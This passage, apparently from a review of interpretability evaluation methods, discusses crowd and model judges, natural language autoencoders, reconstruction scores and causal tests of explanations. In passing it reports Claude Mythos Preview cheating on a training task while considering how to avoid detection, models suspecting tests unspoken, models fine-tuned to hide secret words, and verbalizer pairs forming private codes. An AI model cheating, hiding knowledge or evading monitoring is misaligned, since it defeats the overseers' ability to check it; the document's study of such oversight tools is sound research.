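In the most complete design, raters judge inputs from the whole dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues did this in their crowd study of image neurons, scoring explanations by correlation. Having three people label every image would cost about $600 for each neuron-explanation pair. With 90 chosen images and two raters per image, the cost falls to $0.72 per pair, or $720 for 1,000 pairs.

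With so few raters, the 13% error rate is a serious problem, so the researchers account for it with Bayes' rule, assuming that a concept is present in 1% of images. A rater is 0.87/0.13, or 6.7, times as likely to say "yes" when the concept is present as when it is absent. Two raters saying yes therefore multiply the odds by about 45, from 1 to 99 to 0.45. This gives a probability of 0.31, whereas a majority vote would have recorded the concept as certainly present.

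The study compared five ways of writing short explanations, using 100 neurons from each of two image models, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). The table shows the average correlations from human labels and from SigLIP, an image-and-text model that can label images automatically.

| Method | ResNet-50, people | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT, people | ViT, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
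| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Even the best explanations predict little of these neurons' behaviour across all images, although rater errors also lower the figures. Linear Explanations ranked first even though it chooses from a fixed list of concepts. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, which use language models to write free-form descriptions, did no better than simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the two methods' focus on strong activations, which leads to overly specific descriptions of the top images. Crowd workers may also favour simple descriptions over ones that need expert knowledge.

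The researchers conclude that SigLIP is a reliable substitute for human raters because it ranks the methods similarly. The two rankings are identical on the ViT. On ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect is fourth in SigLIP's ranking and second in the human one, although the differences are small. The comparison also isn't fully independent, because SigLIP helped choose the images that people labelled and helped produce the winning explanations.

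### What agreement with people establishes

Researchers usually validate a language-model judge by having people repeat some of its work. In *C²R* (2026), a paper on training SAEs, three annotators repeated the explaining and judging steps for 30 dictionary features, making 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer as the annotators 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.74.

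These figures are compatible. A 2.7% disagreement rate over 15 predictions is about 0.4 disagreements per feature, and if most features score almost the same, one changed answer can reorder them. The judge may therefore be good enough for averages but unreliable for ranking individual features. Replacing GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5 gave correlations above 0.81, so some of the disagreement would probably remain between any two judges.

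The best-known agreement figure for verbalizers comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested without mentioning it. They ran the verbalizer on 50 tokens from each response and had a model grade each resulting text for awareness of a test. "This is a safety evaluation context" counted, but "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" didn't, because it only describes the coding task. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the model grader on 97% of them.

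That figure shows that the grader reads these texts much as the two researchers do, but the texts could still be false. If the verbalizer had invented the remark about a safety evaluation, the researchers and the grader would both have marked it as awareness, and they would have counted as agreeing. The paper acknowledges that nobody can observe what the model believes. Its evidence for the verbalizer comes from other experiments, in which the measured awareness changed as expected, for example when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic.

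The 97% agreement figure also doesn't measure the error rate for whole responses. The researchers count a response as aware if any of its 50 texts is marked, so a grader that wrongly marked 1% of texts, independently of one another, would flag 39% of responses in which no text should be marked. The actual grader flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. This is better evidence of a low false-alarm rate than the agreement figure is.

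Agreement with human raters means even less when researchers tune the judge on the same cases. To grade reports from AI agents that investigate a misaligned model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until the judge's grades matched theirs. That match doesn't show how well the judge grades new reports. They say only that another judge, which checks the verbalizer's claims against the input text, is generally reliable and sometimes puts claims in the wrong category.

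A judge's verdict is easier to check when the studied model's behaviour determines which verdict is correct. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave Qwen3-8B, a language model, 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one question with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again. If the answer changed, the square had influenced the model. A judge had to work out from the verbalizer's text alone whether this had happened, and the researchers could mark its verdict without a human grader. But when a verdict was wrong, they couldn't tell from it whether the judge or the verbalizer was at fault.

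Another test in the same paper has no such answer. Qwen3-8B invents a record because a tool it needs is broken, and a judge checks the verbalizer's text for phrases such as "mock license records". The researchers know the record is invented, but not whether the model represents it as invented.

Using a judge to train a verbalizer can also make its explanations vague. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded claims that a judge could confirm and penalised those it could refute. Fifty steps of this reward at the end of training made the checkable claims considerably more accurate. When they applied it throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges, presumably because vague claims are harder to refute. A judge that checks only individual claims would miss much of the resulting loss of coverage.

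A single quality score can hide cases where explanations improve in one respect and get worse in another. Lek and colleagues separately score how useful an explanation is for predicting the model's behaviour, how well the source text supports it, and how well it is written. During ordinary verbalizer training, usefulness rose while unsupported details and writing defects became more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw the writing get worse, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

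### Published explanations as an answer key

Another way to grade an explanation is to compare it with one published by human experts. Models often write the reference labels used to grade new dictionary-feature labels, so expert explanations seem a better standard. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between tokens.

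Haklay and colleagues took six published analyses in which researchers had identified the components involved in a task, grouped them and described each group's role. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 ran its own experiments on each component and wrote an explanation. GPT-5 then chose the published description that best matched the explanation. The agent's results looked competitive with the experts', but Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust this result.

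The published explanation can be wrong or incomplete. Experts had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so an agent that described the head more accurately would have received a lower score.

The models may also have memorized the answer. One of the six tasks is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When asked about this task without any experimental results, Claude listed the attention heads involved, with their positions in the network and their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the work. This was hard to notice because the agent's explanations mostly avoided the published terms and didn't match the published findings perfectly.

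The researchers mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones to measure the effect of memory. Performance fell substantially only when more than 70% of the results were shuffled. This drop shows that the agent did use the evidence. Below that level, performance could have held up because the agent relied on memory or because a pattern remained visible through the noise.

Guessing can also earn marks, because the judge has few descriptions to choose from. One task has only two, so a random choice would be right half the time. Good experiments earn no credit when only final answers are compared. The agent tested its ideas on new prompts but scored about the same as a model that read one fixed set of results and answered immediately.

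Haklay and colleagues suggest a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. By this measure, the experts' groups were more coherent than random groups in all five tasks tested, so the published analyses capture real structure. The check applies only to the grouping, so a correct group could still have a wrong description.

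### Can people recognise a false account?

Nobody has published expert explanations of the activations that verbalizers describe, so a person who uses a verbalizer to oversee a model has no reference to check its explanations against. Denamganaï argues that a verbalizer's value for oversight depends on whether people can tell true explanations from false ones. No published study appears to have tested whether they can, and Denamganaï's own experiment uses the verbalizer's reconstructor in place of human readers.

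The existing human studies don't fill the gap. The researchers who graded 186 texts for Anthropic were deciding what each text said, and the crowd workers were labelling images. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes over specific details and to give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. A model judge more often rated such claims as supported by the input text. This doesn't show how well people would do if they followed the advice, especially for claims about the model's reasoning, which can't be checked against the input text.

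## Rebuilding an activation from its description

Anyone reading a verbalizer's text has no known correct description of the activation to compare it with. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, addresses this with a reconstructor that rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The score measures how close the rebuilt vector is to the original, so every description can be scored without labels or human raters. Two outside audits have since tested whether the score depends on the description being true.

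### Verbalizer and reconstructor

Both models start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The activation replaces the numbers that would normally represent that token. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, up to about 500 tokens in total.

The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. The reconstructor has no access to the input text, so whatever it gets right about this particular activation must come from the description.

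Copies of the language model can't describe activations or reconstruct them without further training. A model that hasn't been trained to take a middle-layer activation in place of a word responds with nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 is given ordinary texts cut off at random points and lists the four or five features of each that a language model would rely on to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Because Opus is given the text but not the activation, its summaries can include details that the activation doesn't contain, and the verbalizer may learn from the start to guess at such details.

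Reinforcement learning comes next. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with the closest reconstructions more likely. In the same step, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the new descriptions. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its warm-start style. Without a warm start, some early runs collapsed into garbled text while the reconstruction score kept rising, since the score doesn't require readable English.

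### Fraction of variance explained

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h* is the activation, *ĥ* is its reconstruction, *h̄* is the mean activation, and E denotes an average over many activations. A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 0.50 and the average squared error of the reconstructions is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

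The warm start typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. By the end of training, the pairs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps adds about the same amount each time. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, a day and a half of training on 16 H100 processors raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

The FVE formula gives most weight to whatever makes activations differ most from one another. A fact that matters greatly to an auditor may account for very little of the variance among activations. An FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the description is true, or that it covers 70% of what the activation contains.

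### Why a false addition costs nothing

Let *e* = *h* − *ĥ* be the current error, and suppose that adding one more claim to the description moves the reconstruction by *d*. The squared error then changes by

‖*e* − *d*‖² − ‖*e*‖² = ‖*d*‖² − 2*e*·*d*

If the claim doesn't move the reconstruction, *d* is zero and the verbalizer's reward stays the same. The reward rises if the claim moves the reconstruction closer to the original and falls if it moves it further away, so the claim's truth affects the reward only through any effect it has on *d*.

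The tenant's email mentions a £900 deposit. If the reconstructor returns nearly the same vector for "a £900 deposit" and "a £1,200 deposit", training does not push the verbalizer towards giving the right sum or towards leaving the sum out. If the wrong sum happened to bring the vector slightly closer to the original activation, training would push the verbalizer towards the wrong sum.

The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a pair that was warm-started on implausible statements and then trained in the usual way. According to the figures that Denamganaï quotes, this pair reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary pair. A judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary pair. Text can therefore be nearly all implausible and still give almost the same reconstruction score, although nobody has validated the judge's idea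 of plausibility.

### The developers' own checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that the two models had developed a code that people couldn't read. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the passages and translated the text into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. If the FVE had depended on odd spellings or particular word choices, the French translation should have lowered it sharply.

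Two other rewrites reduced reconstruction accuracy much more. One compressed each description to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims. The researchers attribute the drop to the information that these rewrites removed, which is reasonable. But two contradictory claims can't both be true, so the second result also suggests that some false claims help the reconstructor. Several incompatible guesses from a verbalizer may allow a more accurate reconstruction than a single guess.

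Better reconstruction didn't make the text more truthful. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during the Anthropic team's training. In the ordinary pair from the *How robust* post, the share of claims that were plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, though the two teams used different models and definitions.

The Anthropic team advises trusting themes over details, based on a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims and checked each one against the input. For an input about Korean historical records, "Joseon dynasty historical records" is a claim about the theme, the name of a particular king is more specific, and an alleged quotation is more specific still. Even the false claims were mostly related to the subject. For example, the verbalizer named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of Korean royal annals that the passage didn't mention.

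The team ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim in the final token's description also appeared in the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more often true, but recurrence isn't independent confirmation, because the same verbalizer wrote all ten descriptions and could repeat the same wrong guess.

In the remaining check, the researchers deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstructor's error grew. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. The pattern was noisy in individual texts, and the team calls the reconstructor a weak verifier of single claims. The change in error can also be misleading, because deleting a true claim may not raise the error if another passage repeats it, and deleting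 a false claim may raise it a lot if the wording points towards the right subject.

None of these checks measures how often the verbalizer is right about what the model is planning or why it gave an answer.

### Flipping 1,517 claims

Deleting a claim changes the length and content of a description as well as its accuracy. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used a narrower test on a publicly released pair for the language model Qwen2.5-7B. A language model picked out the specific claims in each description, and another changed one claim at a time to a false alternative, leaving everything else alone. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if this flip lowers the reconstruction score by more than a threshold *τ*:

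*r̃*(*z*) − *r̃*(*z*₋c) > *τ*

In this formula, *z* is the original description and *z*₋c is the version with claim *c* flipped. The score *r̃* is the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction, rescaled so that a description of some other activation scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The unedited descriptions averaged 0.84.

| Drop needed to count as grounded | Share of 1,517 claims | 95% interval |
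|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

At the middle threshold, Dingeto could replace about 98% of the specific claims and barely change the score. Noise doesn't explain the few claims that passed, since 95% of the score changes from flips with no grounding signal were below 0.017.

The 2% is a lower bound, because reconstruction often misses content that is in the activation. In a control, it recovered only 28% of the topics that Dingeto knew were there. If the flip test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share of grounded claims at the middle threshold would be about 7.5%. This estimate is rough because the control used a different procedure, but it suggests that most specific claims would remain ungrounded even after a large correction.

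An ungrounded claim can still be true, because the verbalizer's description may include a correct detail that the reconstructor doesn't use. In that case, a high score is not evidence for the detail.

The quality of the edits mattered a great deal. With one editing model, only 68.4% of the flips changed the intended claim and nothing else. Most of the bad edits also rewrote the surrounding text, which made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. Dingeto used Gemma 4 12B for the reported figures, and 99.3% of its edits were valid.

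Other changes to the same descriptions show what the score does depend on:

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Substitute synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

Most of the score comes from the description's general meaning. Dingeto also gave the reconstructor the beginning of the input text, which scored only 0.27, so the descriptions do more than repeat the input. The input text scores lower partly because the reconstructor was trained on descriptions, not ordinary text.

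Many of the missing specifics may not be in the activation. After correcting for chance, probes recovered the general subject of the text with about 18% accuracy, but specific facts with only about 6%. If a name or number isn't in the activation, a verbalizer that writes one has to guess. Missing information would also limit what a better reconstructor could achieve. However, linear probes may miss information that the activation stores in some other form.

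Rewarding the verbalizer directly for grounded claims didn't help. Dingeto tried two training methods, and both raised their target reward, but mostly because the verbalizer merged and rearranged sentences in ways that scored better. In the separate flip test, the grounded share stayed at 2.5% and 2.0% at the middle threshold, within the original margin of error.

The insensitivity also makes the score easy to exploit. In a further experiment on the small model Pythia-160M, Dingeto replaced true words in descriptions with false ones. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173, but the false word that best preserved the score lowered it by only 0.022.

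### Telling activations apart, and telling true from false

A description can be good enough to pick out its activation from many others and still be of little help in deciding what is true of that activation. Denamganaï calls the first ability identification and the second discrimination, and tested both in October 2026. Training rewards only descriptions from which the original activation can be recovered. It never involves choosing the correct one of two conflicting descriptions of the same activation, which a person overseeing a model needs to do.

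The test used a released verbalizer and reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B and real conversations with chatbots. The reconstructor took the place of a human overseer. It turned each candidate account into a vector, and the account whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the real activation was selected. This setup is easier than a human overseer's task, since a human would have neither the activation nor the reconstructor's joint training with the verbalizer. Even so, the results for the two abilities were very different.

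For identification, each of 40 descriptions competed with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The right one won all 320 comparisons.

To test discrimination, another language model wrote rival descriptions that changed a single claim and kept 96% to 98% of the original tokens. For example, one rival replaced "trademark" with "copyright" in a description of a user's question about trademark compliance. Many attempted rivals only swapped synonyms, such as "advantages" for "benefits", so Denamganaï kept only the 48% that a judge confirmed had changed the meaning. Over 35 conversations, the original scored higher than these rivals 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%), compared with 50% for guessing. Rivals with two or four changed claims were not clearly easier to reject.

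Geometry explains the weak result. The reconstruction is typically about 22 degrees away from the true activation, and changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. Pythagoras, which is accurate enough at these small angles, gives a new error of √(22² + 1.6²), or 22.06 degrees. This matches the measured increase of 0.06 degrees for a one-claim rival. Using another activation's description added 23.86 degrees. Light paraphrases added 1.78 degrees, so the error increased far more for a true account in different words than for a false account in the same words.

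There may still be a small signal for truth. Six kinds of mechanical word swap, which don't deliberately falsify anything, all gave results between 48% and 51%. The rivals' 60.2% is higher, though the uncertainty is large.

Denamganaï could make discrimination look worse than it is by treating the verbalizer's own description as true. Lek and colleagues found that the input text contradicted or failed to support most claims from released verbalizers. If the original claim is false, the comparison is between two false claims, and even a perfect judge of truth could do no better than chance. Dingeto's flip test doesn't need this assumption because it measures only whether the score changes. Its low result makes it more likely that the reconstructor really is insensitive to single claims.

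Both audits also tested claims that someone could check against the conversation. The reconstructor might do better on claims about a model's plans, if the activation represents plans more strongly than details of the text, or it might do worse. Nobody knows which, because testing this requires knowing the plan from another source.

### Why vague text shouldn't win

A score for truth alone would reward empty statements such as "the model is processing text". Denamganaï therefore defines the informativeness of an account *c* as

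*I*(*c*) = −log *μ*(*c*)

where *μ*(*c*) is the share of activations of which the account is true. For "the model is processing text", *μ* is 1 and *I* is 0. Suppose "an email about housing" is true of one activation in a hundred, and "a tenant asking how to recover a deposit" is true of one in ten thousand. With logarithms to base 2, the first carries 6.6 bits and the second 13.3 bits. The informativeness of independent claims adds up, so each further detail increases the total.

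The verbalizer should then write the most informative of the true accounts. Truth has to come first because the formula gives more bits to a more specific account, whether or not it fits this activation. "A tenant asking how to recover a £1,200 deposit" would get more bits than the same account without the amount, but it is false if the deposit in the email is £900.

Nobody can compute *μ* exactly for free text, so the experiment uses rivals that match the original in specificity. "Trademark" and "copyright" are about equally specific, so vagueness gives neither account an advantage.

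### Private codes

Dingeto found private codes between verbalizers and reconstructors. Denamganaï looked for them and found almost none, but the two studied very different systems.

Dingeto's codes appeared in small language models trained from scratch on stories with a fixed template. Each story names a character, a place and an object before the researcher reads the activation. An activity and a final discovery come afterwards, so the activation can't contain them. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and she later juggles and finds a bead. The verbalizer put Mia at a market with a mirror and said she then paints and finds a shell. This description had a reconstruction score of 0.94.

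| Claim in the description | Truth in the story | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends on three false words and hardly on the one true word. "Paint" matters most, even though the story hasn't reached the activity yet. The verbalizer and reconstructor have evidently come to use such words to signal something other than their ordinary meaning.

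Codes of this kind developed in all five runs of standard training. Dingeto confirmed them by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never trained on this verbalizer's output. For the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor. The codes disappeared when Dingeto trained the studied model to keep chosen facts readable by probes.

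Denamganaï had an outside model rewrite real descriptions from the released pair while preserving their meaning. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction from another activation's description. About 5% of the rewrites moved it by more than a quarter of that distance, and nothing in their wording distinguished them from the rest. Dingeto's paraphrases of a released pair's descriptions kept 89% of the score, so the two audits agree where they tested similar systems.

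The difference between the settings probably allows codes to form. The toy stories have only 8 to 20 words for each slot, and small models can easily give those words new uses. The released pair started from a large language model in which "market" already had a rich ordinary meaning, and the warm start and the style penalty both discourage new uses.

Paraphrasing can't rule out every code. If "market" had come to stand for a forest, changing it to "marketplace" would preserve the code. Replacing the reconstructor is a better test. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Anurin in which one model's reconstructor used descriptions from another model's verbalizer. The mismatch caused a loss equal to roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Some of that loss could come from conventions within a pair and some from differences between the models. The flip test gives another reason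 to doubt that codes are common in released pairs, since a code needs grounded claims and Dingeto found very few.

### Rewarding true claims

Reconstruction doesn't reward truth, so in November 2026 Bazzani and Mossing added a reward that does when training verbalizers of Qwen3-8B. A judge compared each description with the text up to that point and with four continuations the model had generated, then scored the description from 1 to 9. The researchers added this score to the reconstruction reward, weighted to account for about half of the variation in the total.

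The reward helped when it was used only in a short final phase of training, but using it throughout made the descriptions vague. For example, one source text announces a Korean language programme's event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary verbalizer placed the event at both Berkeley and Loyola University Chicago. The verbalizer trained with the reward throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which has fewer errors but would fit many more texts.

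To guard against this problem, the judge's instructions gave almost no credit for vague statements. They penalised false claims but not uncheckable ones. A verbalizer that is unsure of a university's name can therefore score better by leaving it out than by guessing. Leaving out guesses is good, but a verbalizer that can't tell which details the activation supports will also leave out supported ones.

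The short phase largely avoided this. A judge's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6, and most other test scores did not drop much. The exception was that, after the extra reward, the verbalizer less often mentioned a concept, such as a particular object, that the researchers had inserted into the model's activations.

### Better reconstruction, worse audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that during training, their verbalizers improved on five tests with known answers, although on one, accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%. They offer this as evidence that reconstruction makes descriptions more informative. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs in more detail and found that this holds mainly early in training. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 steps. Between steps 100 and 500, reconstruction kept improving, but the other scores moved in different directions.

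Scores on two of the tests declined. In one, Qwen3-8B had to answer a mathematics problem without writing out any working, and a judge checked whether the description mentioned a plausible method, such as finding a remainder. In the other, a judge guessed from the descriptions when a book was written. This second test belongs to a set that covers knowledge the model can't readily report. Scores for recovering a secret word and for detecting inserted concepts kept rising for most of training.

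Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the method of solving a problem contributes little to the shape of the activation, so longer training replaces mention of the method with material that helps reconstruction more. Quoting the input is one way to use a description's limited space. When a variant received activations from 12 consecutive tokens, its descriptions quoted runs of 11.2 tokens from the input on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text, and no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. A description can therefore get most of a good reconstruction score by quoting the input verbatim, which would tell an auditor nothing new.

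Deciding when to stop training requires a measure other than the FVE, because the verbalizer with the highest FVE may already have lost some of the information an auditor wants.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that invented names and numbers are only part of the problem. They distinguish the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that characterises what the state does. In their example, a state is described as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the words about apology to find the right region of activation space. If so, removing the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

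A description can also be accurate without explaining anything. In the test of how Claude Haiku 3.5 gets from "Dallas" in the question to "Austin" in the answer, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas. Only the first indicates how Texas connects Dallas to Austin. If the reconstructor recovered only the idea of Texas, both phrases would score the same.

On this view, the deletion results don't show that the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. False claims related to the text mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that closeness of subject would predict this, with true claims scoring best because they are usually closest. The experiment also deleted only claims about the input, so claims about a state's function have not had even this weak test.

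This matters most in audits. Anthropic's plain-language announcement of the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions revealed that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. That is a claim about purpose, but the activation might instead represent the task's rules or the topic of detection, and the reconstruction score couldn't distinguish between these possibilities.

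The best reply is that the developers don't use the score as proof but treat descriptions as hypotheses and test them with other methods, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. That led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the questions had been translated but the answers had not. The data would have been faulty whatever the reconstruction score was, and the researchers might have taken much longer to find it without the descriptions.

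There is also evidence that the text can carry content from the model that isn't in the input. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to a verbalizer. The verbalizer's text revealed the secret word for most of the models. A summary of the input couldn't reliably reveal it, since the secret comes from the fine-tuning. Training the verbalizer further on such differences improved its results on models it hadn't trained on.

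Finding a secret word still only identifies what the activation contains, not how the model uses it. The reply therefore justifies using the method to generate leads, but it does not answer the objection to the score. Identifying and characterising are also harder to separate than the "sorry" example suggests. "The model expects a rhyme with rabbit" both identifies a state and describes its function, and a reconstructor might respond to both.

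Independent checks are least available where the tool would be most useful, which is a harder problem for the developers. A team can look for faulty training data, but it has no comparable way to check whether a model believes it is being tested. Descriptions mentioned testing less often when the prompts were more realistic, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the same would happen if the model's state represented that a prompt looks artificial, rather than a belief about being tested.

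They propose that every report separate the two kinds of claim and publish the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum estimate for the rest. They don't conclude that people should stop using verbalizers. To test a claim about function, they suggest that a researcher edit that claim alone and compare the reconstructions before and after. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, the researcher can add the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

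## Causal tests of an explanation

An explanation can predict exactly when a unit fires and still be wrong about what the unit does. For example, a unit that fires on court citations might have no effect on the rest of the network, or it might only make a year in brackets more likely as the next token. Every score computed from activations would be the same in both cases, so a researcher has to change something inside the network and measure the effect.

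The usual causal test of an explanation is to change the unit and watch the model's output. A verbalizer and its reconstructor allow two more tests. A researcher can edit a description, use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a vector, and steer the model by adding that vector to its activations. The researcher can also change the model's state and check whether the description changes to match.

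### Swapping a neuron's value

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons both by observation and by intervention. For the observational test, they sampled 300 explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8. The explanations' predictions of when neurons would fire had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an average F1 of 0.56. The same explanations scored 0 when paired with random neurons, so they carried information, but they were often wrong. One neuron's explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but the neuron fired about as strongly when the researchers replaced the adjectives with opposites such as "drastic" and "enormous". Within this high-scoring group, the simulation score had almost no correlation with F1 (−0.1).

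The intervention test copies a neuron's value from one prompt to another. Suppose a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researcher runs it on "The year after 2000 is", records the neuron's value, and runs the first prompt again with that value in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year to the answer, the model should output 2001. For each of six concepts, Huang and colleagues built two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital, and used only inputs that GPT-2 XL gets right. The score is the share of 256 prompt pairs on which the output changes as predicted.

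The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, so they swapped groups. They chose the neurons in a layer at random, by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, or by how selectively they fired on the concept's tokens. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation had about as much effect as random ones. For numbers, they had more effect than random ones, but far less than the neurons that fired selectively.

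The result for single neurons is weak evidence about the explanations, because if hundreds of neurons share a function, swapping one will have no effect even when its explanation is right. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence against the explanations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that fired most selectively accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect, so a smaller group that mattered did exist, but GPT-4's explanations failed to identify it.

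### Describing a feature by its effects

Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the contexts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. It is active in contexts where such words are likely to come next, but those contexts have nothing simple in common, so its detection score was only 0.6.

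To score descriptions of effects, they measure how much more probable the description becomes after a scorer model has read text written under the intervention:

*S* = E[log *p*(*z* | *i*)] − E[log *p*(*z* | *g*)]

Here *z* is the description, *i* is text that the studied model generates while the researchers alter the feature, and *g* is text it generates normally. If the description's average log-probability is −20 after normal text and −17 after text generated with the feature altered, *S* is 3.

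Intervention strength is a confound because a strong enough intervention makes a model repeat the same few words, which are very easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, which they define as the average KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the altered and normal next-token probabilities. At equal strength, features of a trained SAE scored higher than those of a random SAE, and real descriptions scored higher than ones assigned at random.

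Across features, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. This suggests that a low fuzzing score sometimes means the explainer should have looked at the feature's effects instead of its inputs. It doesn't show that the same explanation can pass one test and fail the other, because the fuzzing scores were for explanations written from the features' inputs and the intervention scores were for separate explanations written from their effects.

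In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) applied both kinds of test to input-based and output-based descriptions. The input-based descriptions came from the texts that activate a feature most. GPT-4o mini wrote the output-based ones from a list of tokens. One version listed the tokens that the feature's direction promotes or suppresses when multiplied by the model's output matrix. The other listed the tokens whose scores changed most when the researchers amplified the feature.

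The inputs that activate a feature and the effects of amplifying it can each show only part of what the feature represents. One feature activates on sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. A reader given only one of these descriptions would not arrive at the combined meaning, which covers trade wars, bidding wars and culture wars.

For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first set activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the studied model wrote 12 short texts with the feature amplified and 12 with each of two random features amplified instead. A judge then chose which of the three sets matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

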